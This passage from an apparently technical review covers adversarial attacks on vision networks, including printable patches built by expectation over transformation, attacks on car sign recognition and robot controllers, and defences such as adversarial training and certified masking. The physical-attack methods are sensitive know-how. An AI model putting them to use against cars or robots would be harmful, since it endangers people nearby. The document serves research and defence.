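Changing the adjacent pixel worked about seven times as often as changing a random one on LeNet, a small early network, and ten times as often on the ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the small regions of the picture that each feed a single internal unit, because neighbouring pixels share many of these fields. The similar figures for two very different networks fit this explanation. But the test started only from pixels that had worked, and moving the change by one position made it fail about two times in three, so the pixel's exact position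 matters as well as its region.

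## Adversarial patches and stickers

A patch is a weaker attack per pixel than a sparse edit, because its pixels must stay together, while a sparse edit can use the most harmful pixels wherever they are. Changing fifty scattered pixels fools a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that a square of 16 by 16 pixels, 256 in all, fooled a ResNet-50 on only 30.6% of pictures. The comparison is rough, since the two networks were trained differently and the 30.6% figure seems to be an average over good and bad patch positions.

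Attackers accept the handicap because a patch can be used outside the computer. Anyone can print a sticker, but nobody can paint dots on a street so that each fills exactly one pixel of a passing camera's image. The sticker can be plainly visible because many systems run without a person checking each picture, as Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch*. One patch can also work on many pictures, whereas the attacks in the previous section start afresh for each one.

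Confining the change to one region also helps defenders. Certified defences such as *PatchCleanser* (2021) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cover one region of the image after another and compare the classifier's predictions.

### One patch for many pictures

Printed attacks are slightly older than the universal patch. Brown and colleagues mention spectacle frames that made face-recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else, and 2017 work by Evtimov and others that attacked stop signs with either a full-size poster or a few stickers. The attackers designed each one for a single face or kind of sign, but Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work beside any object, in a scene the attacker had never seen.

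An altered picture that fools a classifier on screen often stops working when a camera sees it from another angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for one image. Brown and colleagues applied the idea to a patch p:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,\ell}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, \ell, t)\big)\Big].$$

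Here ŷ is the wrong label the attacker wants, such as "toaster". A(p, x, ℓ, t) is the picture x with the patch p rotated and resized by the transformation t and placed at location ℓ. 𝔼 is the average over random choices of x, ℓ and t.

Averaging over pictures means the attacker needn't know what else will be in view, and averaging over locations means they needn't control where the patch appears in the frame. LaVAN, a patch attack from about the same time, shows why averaging over locations is useful. *PatchCleanser* describes LaVAN as aimed at digital images, and according to Gu and colleagues, a LaVAN patch made to fool a ResNet on one picture at one position fails if it moves by a single pixel. Varying the patch's size simulates different distances from the camera, and rotating it simulates a crooked sticker or a tilted camera.

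The logarithm also heavily penalizes a patch that fails completely on some pictures. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 on half the pictures and 0.001 on the rest, while another gives it 0.4 on all of them. The first has the higher average probability, 0.45, but its average logarithm is −3.5, against −0.9 for the second. The patch that works moderately well on every picture therefore scores higher on the objective.

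In the best-known demonstration, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of five networks that Brown and colleagues had used to make the patch. They also tried the patch on a phone application that they had not used to make it, and it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. The weaker effect may be partly because they had not allowed for the way a printer changes colours. Averaging over variations when making a patch protects it only against the variations included, and even the printable version works best within 20 degrees of upright.

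Later attacks targeted more specific systems. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes patches against road-sign classifiers, tested outdoors in varied conditions, and a universal patch against automatic shop checkouts.

### Why a small region can outweigh the rest

Brown and colleagues trace the weakness to the task itself. A photograph may contain several things, but the training data give it only one label, so the network learns to name whatever stands out most. A patch can then win by standing out more than any real object does. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, and it worked much less well than the patches. The patch is evidently a stronger signal for "toaster" than a toaster is. (A written word can mislead some classifiers too, but through its meaning.)

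The way a convolutional network pools its evidence shows how this is possible. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224-by-224 picture to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each of which responds to a large area around it. It averages the 49 responses and computes the label scores as weighted sums of the average. Because both steps are linear, the score for a label c is simply the average of 49 local scores:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} s_c(p).$$

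Suppose 48 positions each favour "banana" over "toaster" by 5 points, a total of 240 points. If the last position favours "toaster" by 250, the average also favours "toaster". Nothing in the design limits how large a local score can be, so one position can outweigh all the others. A patch doesn't need such an extreme value, because the areas overlap and it can affect several positions at once. If it affects nine, the other 40 contribute 200 points for "banana", so each of the nine needs to favour "toaster" by a little over 22 points.

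Pixels near the centre influence more internal units in a ResNet than pixels in the corners do. Gu and colleagues found that attacks on ResNets succeeded more often near the centre, even when the main object was in a corner.

A vision transformer spreads information differently. It cuts the picture into square tiles, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224-by-224 picture gives 196 tokens, and the network adds one more, from which it reads the label. In every layer each token becomes a weighted average of all 197. The weight that token i gives to token j is

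$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(Z_{ij'})},$$

where Z measures how well the two tokens match. If all the matches are equally good, each token gets 1/197, or about 0.5% of the weight. Now suppose an attacker alters one tile so that its match value is 8 points above the rest. Its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or about 94%. If that happens for every i, all 197 tokens consist mostly of the attacked one after a single layer. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a change has to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

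### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Gu and colleagues tested whether this makes transformers easier to fool. They compared two DeiT transformers with ResNets of similar size and trained each pair with the same recipe, because the recipe can affect how often a patch works. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a patch fooled a ResNet-18 on 51.3% of pictures when the network was trained with one stabilising technique and on 71.1% when a second was added, although accuracy on unaltered pictures was about the same.

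The attack was white-box and computed a new pattern for each picture. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified pictures that became misclassified when the attack could rewrite one to four of the 196 tiles.

| Tiles rewritten (share of picture) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5%) | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 (1.0%) | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
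| 3 (1.5%) | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 (2.0%) | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The attack fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50 when it used a single tile, and fooled both kinds of network almost every time when it used more than four. The transformers also did worse than the ResNets when the attacker enlarged a single square patch, and when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label (it succeeded 24.9% of the time on DeiT-small and 7.4% on ResNet-50).

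Accidental damage had the opposite effect. When Gu and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the tiles, DeiT-small made mistakes on 7.4% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. The attention maps suggest that the transformer gives damaged tiles less weight. If so, the same mechanism could protect it from damage that looks uninformative but make it more vulnerable to a tile designed to attract attention.

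Several findings support this explanation. MLP-Mixer, a network that also works on tiles but has no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet, with 31.4% of pictures fooled. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local groups of tiles, were also about as robust as a ResNet. Dividing all the Z values by a constant greater than 1, which makes the weights more even, improved DeiT's resistance. In the example above, dividing by 2 would cut the attacked token's weight from 94% to about 22%.

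But the attacked tile probably dominates attention less than Gu and colleagues assume in their analysis, which gives it an attention weight "close to 1". They also measured the share of the total gradient for the wrong label that fell inside the attacked square. It was 2.2% on DeiT-small, about four times the square's share of the picture, and 0.55% on ResNet-50, roughly the same as the square's share. The gradient doesn't measure attention directly, but if one tile supplied nearly all the information, it should account for much more than 2.2% of the gradient.

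The 61.5% figure also depends on the square exactly covering one tile. When the square was in a random position and overlapped several tiles, the rate for DeiT-small dropped to 47.9%. An attacker with a real sticker can't line it up with the network's grid, so the lower figure is the better guide to a physical attack.

*Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks under an attack designed around attention, but in the attack's weaker variants the ranking depended on how many pixels in a tile it changed and how strongly. That may be why transformers look weak here even though the transformer XCiT did best against scattered pixels in the previous section. XCiT had also been trained on attacked images, unlike the DeiT models, so the two results don't conflict.

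Studies with larger patches can't settle the question, because most networks fail. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports high attack success against two convolutional networks and several transformers, including Swin, with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, or 8% of a 224-by-224 picture. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), Cools, Maathuis and colleagues tested four transformers that classified pictures by whether they showed a person. Their patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people, but the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, enough to hide many people from a human observer as well. Cools and colleagues attribute the best result to training on a larger image collection, but the patch for that network had also gone through fewer optimisation steps than the one for its closest counterpart (3,024 against 4,015).

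How often patches fool convolutional networks depends considerably on the patch's position and the picture's quality. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) placed 10-by-10-pixel patches on pictures that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly. The patches fooled it on 18% of the pictures when placed at random and on 27% when a second program chose the position. (The paper gives the patch's area as 2% of the picture, but its figure of 4.98% for a 50-by-50 patch implies 0.2%.) In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches used against a ResNet-18 succeeded 46.1% of the time on clean pictures and 77% to 78% of the time on noisy ones. Some of that increase may come from mistakes that the noise would have caused without any patch.

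### Making objects vanish or appear

An object detector considers many candidate boxes and reports those whose confidence exceeds a threshold. An attacker can therefore use a patch to suppress a box, so that the detector misses a pedestrian or a stop sign, or to create a box where there is no object.

Suppressing a detection is harder than creating one because several candidate boxes usually overlap the same object. If three of them have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, a suppressing patch has to push all three below 0.5, since the object is still detected if any one of them stays above it. A creating patch needs to raise only one candidate above the threshold.

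Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make an object detector report a toaster without changing its other detections (creation). Much of the later work aimed to stop detectors from reporting objects that are present (suppression). Cools and colleagues adapted a method that used clothing patterns to hide people from object detectors, and they simulated creases in the fabric so that the pattern would still work on a moving body. They describe border control and surveillance as the settings where a missed person matters most.

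### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Most research on attacks against traffic sign recognition uses models that academics trained themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), published at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested physical attacks from earlier papers on the commercial systems in cars. Some of the attacks were meant to hide a real sign, and others to make a car recognise a sign that wasn't there. Overall, they succeeded much less often than expected, though an attack could be completely reliable against one function of one system and still fail elsewhere.

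The researchers think a design they call spatial memorization, which is common in commercial systems, may be a major reason. Once the system has recognised a sign at some spot, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed that spot, even if the camera no longer picks it up. A hiding attack must therefore work during the whole approach. If a sticker hides a sign in 95% of video frames, the car takes 60 frames to reach it, and the frames are independent, the chance of the system missing the sign every time is 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%. The same memory helps an attack that creates a false sign. If the attack works in only 5% of frames, it has a 95% chance of working at least once in those 60 frames.

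Real frames are not independent, since a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. A system may also require several recognitions before it accepts a sign. Still, the example shows that a success rate measured on single images can overstate the danger of one attack and understate that of another. The researchers proposed new measures of success that take the memory into account, and some earlier claims did not hold up under them.

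Besides memorization, the attacks may also have failed because the commercial models differ from the academic ones, much as Brown and colleagues' patch lost most of its effect on an unfamiliar phone application. The study shows that success on laboratory models poorly predicts success on a car, but it doesn't establish that the cars are safe. A patch designed for one particular system might work better than attacks borrowed from the literature.

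### Robots that act on camera images

Recent patch research has turned to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the robot's next movements. Memory protects a car from a few bad frames, but a robot's mistakes may compound because one wrong movement changes what its camera sees next.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, OpenVLA, on 40 simulated tasks. The model completed 68.75% of its runs without a patch, and none of 240 with a 50-by-50-pixel patch in the background of the image. The patch came from an attack called UADA, which looks for a pattern that drives the predicted movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The study also included two controls that many patch studies lack. The success rate was 67.92% with a plain grey square in the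 same places, and 69.58% with a square made of the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. The drop in success therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels, not from their colours or from covering the background.

Three other attacks left OpenVLA with success rates of 0%, 3.33% and 8.75%. A second model, NORA, performed better under UADA. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used UADA on two further models but showed the patch only intermittently. The table gives the percentage of runs each model completed.

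| Model | No patch | Patch appears 3 times | Patch appears 10 times | Patch always present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75 | – | – | 0.00 |
| NORA | 61.25 | – | – | 37.08 |
| π0.5 | 54.4 | 46.8 | 26.0 | – |
| SmolVLA | 41.4 | 18.6 | 6.2 | – |

The first two models worked on 40 tasks and the last two on ten long ones, so the rows are not directly comparable. For the last two models, the patch did much more damage when it appeared more often. Ten appearances roughly halved π0.5's success rate and cut SmolVLA's to about a seventh of its original level. Both studies mainly aimed to test programs that find a patch and weaken its influence, and these programs recovered only part of the loss.

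All these figures come from simulations, in which a patch doesn't fade, crease or catch the light. Results on physical robots are fewer and less precise. Zhu and colleagues report that UADA's developers measured average failure rates of up to 100% in simulation but an attack success rate of just over 43% in real trials. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested a physical robot with a patch made without using that robot's control model, and the robot failed in every run. The paper presents this as a qualitative demonstration and gives no success rate over many trials. It says transfer to a real robot is harder because the software smooths the robot's path and the mechanics have some slack, so a few wrong commands may not ruin the movement.

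Earlier attacks assumed access to a robot's entire run. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used only a short opening stretch to make a patch for the rest, and report much lower task success both in simulation and on real robots. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and aims to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. This is harder than making the robot fail, because almost any sufficiently wrong movement can spoil a task, but only certain movements will produce the chosen action.

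## Training and certifying classifiers against small changes

An attack that finds harmful changes quickly can also help defend a classifier. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. This makes many attacks fail, but it doesn't prove that the classifier resists changes the training attack missed. A certificate provides such a proof. Most certificates work by hiding part of the picture and checking that the classifier's answer stays the same.

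### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training uses each picture's loss after the worst change within the pixel budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|S| \le k,\; v} \; L\big(\theta,\, x_i[S \leftarrow v],\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem again, with a loss in place of the margin, and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, approximated it with sPGD, the gradient attack that adjusts both the choice of pixels and their colours. Their method, sparse adversarial training (sAT), repeats this loop:

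1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with up to 20 steps of sPGD, using the network's current weights, and stop as soon as the network misclassifies it.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures and move the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

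Their other method, sTRADES, adds the loss on the unaltered pictures so that the network doesn't lose too much accuracy on them. It also replaces the hard label of an attacked picture, such as "100% cat", with a soft label, the network's own prediction for the unaltered picture, such as "80% cat, 15% dog, 5% other".

During training, both methods let the attack change more pixels than the test allows, 120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10. A 20-step attack often picks poor pixels, and letting it change more of them makes it more likely to include some harmful ones.

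The table shows Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last three columns give robust accuracy at k = 20 under three attacks of increasing strength. For sPGD, which has two versions, the table gives the lower result.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | PGD₀ | sPGD | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against PGD₀ | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
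| Against PGD₀, with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

Networks trained with sAT gain this robustness but lose 9.4 points of ordinary accuracy, and those trained with sTRADES lose 4.1 points. The networks trained against PGD₀, an older gradient attack, lost 16.4 points without TRADES and 3.9 points with it, and gained almost no robustness. They withstood PGD₀ on more than half of the pictures, but a stronger attack fooled them on nearly all.

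### Robust accuracy under a stronger attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested the sAT and sTRADES networks in 2026 with GRS, the attack that uses the gradient to pick candidate changes but keeps only those that lower the margin. At k = 20, sAT had a robust accuracy of 34.8% and sTRADES 58.0%. No network trained only against L∞ or L2 changes exceeded 11.8% in the same experiments, so training on sparse edits helps against them.

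The two versions of sPGD alone had suggested about 75% for sAT, some 40 points too high, and 80% to 84% for sTRADES. Results for sAT at several budgets show how such an error could come to light:

| Robust accuracy of sAT (%) | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPGD, lower of two versions | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

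The results under sPGD barely change when the budget rises from five pixels to 30. An attacker with 30 pixels can make every change available to an attacker with five, and many more, so this suggests that sPGD is failing to use the larger budget. Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and uses only the classifier's scores, did use the extra pixels.

The gradient is worse than useless for choosing pixels on these networks. Partway through a search, the correlation between the gradient's ranking of pixels and their true effects was −0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES. The colour that the gradient suggested was the best of the eight extremes 13% and 11% of the time, about as often as a random guess would be. sPGD was the training attack, and training favours any weights that make it fail. Weights can do that by removing harmful pixels or by making the gradient point to harmless ones, and the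 results suggest that both happened. (One result remains unexplained. GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, and its use of the gradient contributed to that, although no measurement of single changes favoured the gradient.)

A defence therefore needs testing with attacks other than the one used in training, including at least one that doesn't rely on gradients. Zhong and Liu did this by including Sparse-RS, which is why their figures of 36.2% and 61.7% were only a few points too high. If every picture on which either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeded is counted as a failure, the newer figures fall to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES.

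### Unstable training

Each of the 20 attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass, so sAT took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A one-step attack would need much less computation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried it and found that robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for sAT and 31.0% for sTRADES.

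The failed sAT network had learned to resist only the one-step attack, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. It classified more pictures correctly after the one-step attack (90.4%) than before it (77.5%). Networks with this problem that were trained against faint changes often fail when the same change is made smaller. But when the sparse changes were scaled down, the sAT network's accuracy stayed above 69% at every strength tested. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels, rather than changing the right ones by the wrong amount. Several known remedies that adjust only the amount did not solve the problem.

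Accuracy on unaltered pictures also swung widely during training. The reason may be that a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst changes for two nearby sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and L^adv is the loss after the worst change, then Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla L^{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) - \nabla L^{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4L_\theta .$$

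The constants L_θθ, L_θx and L_θ measure how fast the network's scores and their gradients can vary. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term goes to zero but the others may not, so the training gradient can jump. The Euclidean distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can reach √720, or about 26.8, for two sparse edits of 120 pixels each, but at most about 3.5 for faint changes of up to 8/255.

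This distance can't be the whole explanation. With a one-pixel budget it is at most √6, or about 2.4, yet the measured loss surface was still more sharply curved than in standard training against L1, L2 or L∞ changes.

Zhong and colleagues tried to smooth the loss. Mixing in the loss on unaltered pictures shrinks the second and third terms of the bound, but alone it raised one-step robust accuracy to only 2.6%. Soft labels based on the network's earlier predictions raised it to 29.3%. The best combination, one-step sTRADES with these soft labels and random noise on the training pictures, reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% in five and a half hours for the original sTRADES.

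The combination's robust accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of the original sTRADES, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 82.5%, against 89.8% for the original. sPGD came within two points of Sparse-RS on the new network, whereas it was 20 points behind on the original. Smoothing the loss seems to have made the gradient informative again, so tests of the new network are less likely to give misleading results. The 2026 experiments with GRS did not include the new network, and its robust accuracy may be lower than 63.0% under that attack.

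### Certificates from a few random pixels

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, made many copies of a picture, each keeping only a few random pixels, and had a classifier label every copy. The most common label was the final answer. The classifier needs special training because an ordinary one would perform poorly on pictures missing more than 90% of their pixels.

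The proof compares an altered picture with its original. If a copy happens to keep none of the altered pixels, it is identical to the copy of the original that keeps the same positions, so it gets the same vote. Only copies with at least one altered pixel can change their votes. For a picture of d pixels, of which each copy keeps s and the attacker alters k, the share of such copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s}\Big/\binom{d}{s}.$$

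Take a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels, 75 kept and 5 altered. The chance that a copy keeps none of the five is

$$\frac{949}{1024}\times\frac{948}{1023}\times\frac{947}{1022}\times\frac{946}{1021}\times\frac{945}{1020} \approx 0.683,$$

so Δ is about 0.317. In the worst case, every copy with an altered pixel had voted for the winning label and now votes for the same rival. A label with a vote share above 0.5 + 0.317 = 0.817 still has more than half the votes after that, and no choice of five pixels or their colours can change the answer.

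There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the true vote share must be estimated from a random sample. With 10,000 sampled copies and an accepted risk of one in 1,000 that the estimate is too high, Hoeffding's inequality requires a safety margin of about 1.9 percentage points. The winning label then needs about 83.6% of the sampled votes. The resulting certificate holds with high statistical confidence, which is slightly weaker than absolute proof.

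The required share rises quickly with the number of altered pixels, from 0.573 for one to 0.997 for nine. For ten, Δ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Keeping fewer pixels makes each copy less likely to include an altered one, but also harder to recognise. To certify any CIFAR-10 picture against 20 altered pixels, the number used in the sAT tests, each copy could keep at most 34 of its 1,024 pixels.

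Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the handwritten digits in MNIST against any change to eight pixels. Digits are an easy case because a few dozen pixels can reveal much of the shape.

Part of the loss comes from assuming that all the remaining votes go to one rival. Suppose the winner has 0.75 of the votes and no other label has more than 0.05. The winner's share is below the 0.817 needed under that assumption, but a five-pixel attack can lower it only to about 0.433 and raise a rival's only to 0.367, so the winner stays first. In 2022, Jia and colleagues derived an almost tight bound and extended it to certify that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few choices, which is easier than certifying that it stays first. With five altered pixels, they certified that the correct label stays in the top three on 69.2% of ImageNet pictures.

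### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verification examines the original network, without hiding pixels or voting. For one fixed set of pixels, a verifier can let each value range from 0 to 1 and calculate limits on every later layer. If the margin's lower limit is above zero, no colours in those pixels can make the network misclassify the image. Checking every set is difficult because a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.3 × 10¹² sets of five pixels.

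Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, reduced the work of verification by checking larger sets of pixels. If a network withstands every change to a set of 50 pixels, it also withstands every change to the 2,118,760 five-pixel sets inside it. In the best case, a few million large sets could cover all the five-pixel ones. When the verifier cannot prove that a large set is safe, their program, Calzone, splits it into smaller sets and tries again. Calzone handled changes to up to five pixels, usually within minutes but sometimes in hours.

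The result is exact because the program ends with either a proof or a harmful change, whereas randomized ablation may fail to certify a picture even when no attack on it can succeed. But exact verification becomes much harder as networks and pictures grow, while ablation needs only the classifier's outputs and works with a network of any size.

### Why patches are easier to certify

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels contains 25 altered pixels, far more than the limit of nine in the example above. If each copy keeps 75 random pixels, about 85% of copies include part of the patch. But because these 25 pixels lie together, a defence can instead keep pixels that also lie together.

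Suppose each copy of a 32-by-32 picture keeps a band of four neighbouring columns and hides the rest. There are 32 such bands if they can wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. It can therefore switch at most eight votes from the winner to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. Because the classifier can label all 32 copies, this certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty. Levine and Feizi published this kind of defence against patches in 2020 as "(de)randomized smoothing".

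PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet instead use networks whose internal units each respond to only a small part of the image. A patch can then affect only a few local scores, and the defences mask suspiciously high scores or limit their size. This addresses the weakness behind the toaster patch, where one extreme local score could outweigh all the others. But networks limited to small parts of the image recognise fewer objects, as do networks limited to bands.

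### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser hides a small part of the picture and keeps the rest, so it can use an ordinary accurate classifier. It slides a blank mask over the picture, using enough positions that at least one mask completely hides any patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Classify the picture without a mask and then once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
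2. If some mask gives a different answer, keep that mask in place and add every other mask in turn.
3. If the different answer survives every second mask, return it. If no different answer survives, return the answer for the unmasked picture.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and before any attack the classifier says "dog" under every pair of masks. An attacker now adds a patch. One mask, M*, hides it completely. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, state the key fact in one line. For any mask M,

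$$M^*\big(M(x_{\text{patched}})\big) = M^*\big(M(x)\big).$$

The two pictures differ only inside the patch, and M* overwrites that region with fixed values. Applying any pair of masks that includes M* therefore turns both pictures into the same masked picture, which the classifier labels "dog".

If the patch makes the classifier label the unmasked picture "toaster", applying M* changes the label to "dog". The label stays "dog" under every second mask, because every pair that includes M* gives "dog", so the procedure can return it. A wrong label can't pass this check. If some other mask M leaves the patch visible and the label is "toaster", adding M* as the second mask changes it to "dog". If the unmasked picture is still labelled "dog", any different labels fail the same check and the procedure returns "dog". The final label is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like and wherever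 it is.

A six-by-six grid of mask positions gives 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, so certifying a picture takes 666 predictions. In normal use, a picture that gets the same label under every mask needs only 37 predictions, one for each mask and one for the unmasked picture.

The masks must be much larger than the patch. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can start at 193 different columns. If six masks divide these positions among them, each must cover the patch at up to 33 positions, so it must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Two such masks can hide about 16% of the picture, so developers train the classifier on pictures with large squares blanked out.

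*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with PatchCleanser and several older defences. For those defences, the table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, in per cent, and certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test pictures with both a correct answer and a certificate.

| Defence | ImageNet, patch of 2%: unaltered | Certified | CIFAR-10, patch of 2.4%: unaltered | Certified |
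|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 84.2 | 9.3 |
| (De)randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 26.0 | 83.9 | 47.3 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 78.8 |
| PatchCleanser with vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 |

Without any defence, the same transformer classifies 84.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so PatchCleanser lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Much of its lead over older methods probably comes from being able to use such a strong classifier.

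### One round of masks

CertMask drops the second round. It places the masks so densely that several, usually six, each hide any possible patch completely. It then classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label has exactly six votes, it returns that label, assuming these votes came from the six masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the label with the most votes.

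On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for the transformer and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The transformer's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 84.5%. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, certified accuracy rises from 89.1% to 96.4%.

The CertMask paper also describes its method as needing less computation than PatchCleanser, because the amount grows in proportion to the number of masks, n, rather than n². But CertMask uses many more masks. A 48-pixel mask completely hides a 32-pixel patch only if the patch's centre falls within the middle 16 by 16 pixels of the mask. By the paper's formula, covering a 224-pixel picture three times in one direction and twice in the other therefore takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, whereas PatchCleanser makes 666 predictions for all its single masks and pairs of masks.

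Larger masks would reduce the number to 48 if they were 120 pixels wide, but they hide more of the picture. When Lyu and colleagues widened the masks from 40 to 120 pixels, the transformer's certified accuracy fell from about 76% to 62%. Much of CertMask's advantage over PatchCleanser may therefore come from smaller masks. (The paper also reports about 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide. This is hard to reconcile with 62% for 120-pixel masks, since a mask must be wider than the patch it hides.)

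A more basic problem is that none of the paper's four theorems proves that the vote returns the correct label. The theorems concern how many masks cover a patch. Suppose the correct label is "dog" and there are 36 masks. Six hide the patch, and the classifier outputs "dog" for each of them. For the other 30, it outputs "dog" once and "toaster" 29 times. "Dog" then has seven votes instead of exactly six, so the rule falls back to the majority label, "toaster". An attacker may not be able to arrange such a vote in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out. The reported certified accuracies need an additional argument to count as proofs in the same sense as PatchCleanser's.

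A single round of masking can still support a weaker guarantee, that the system won't give a wrong label without a warning, though it may not find the correct one. Zhou and colleagues describe defences that raise this warning whenever any mask changes the label. If the original picture keeps its correct label under every mask, a successful patch always triggers the warning, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the label given to the patched picture without a mask.

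### Pictures that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an unaltered test picture whose correct label is known, and guarantees that adding a patch later would not cause the procedure to mislabel it. A system in use receives pictures that may already contain a patch, and Zhou and colleagues show that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture whose patch has fooled the classifier. The classifier gives the correct label when a mask hides the patch and a wrong label when the picture is unmasked, but the certificate requires the two labels to agree. The procedure may still recover the correct label, but the user has no proof that it is correct.

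Adding more masks in the same way doesn't solve this. A certificate for an incoming picture has to cover every picture that differs from it by one patch, because the unknown original is one of them. If the incoming picture already has a patch, some of those pictures differ from the original in two places. To certify them, a method that treats them as ordinary two-patch pictures has to allow for even more patches, and so on.

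MRCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids this by treating unaltered and patched pictures differently:

- If the answer stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert treats the picture as unaltered and returns that answer. It issues a certificate if the answer also survives every set of three.
- If not, it looks for one mask whose answer survives any two further masks, which indicates a single patch. It returns that answer and certifies it if some single mask's answer survives any three further masks.
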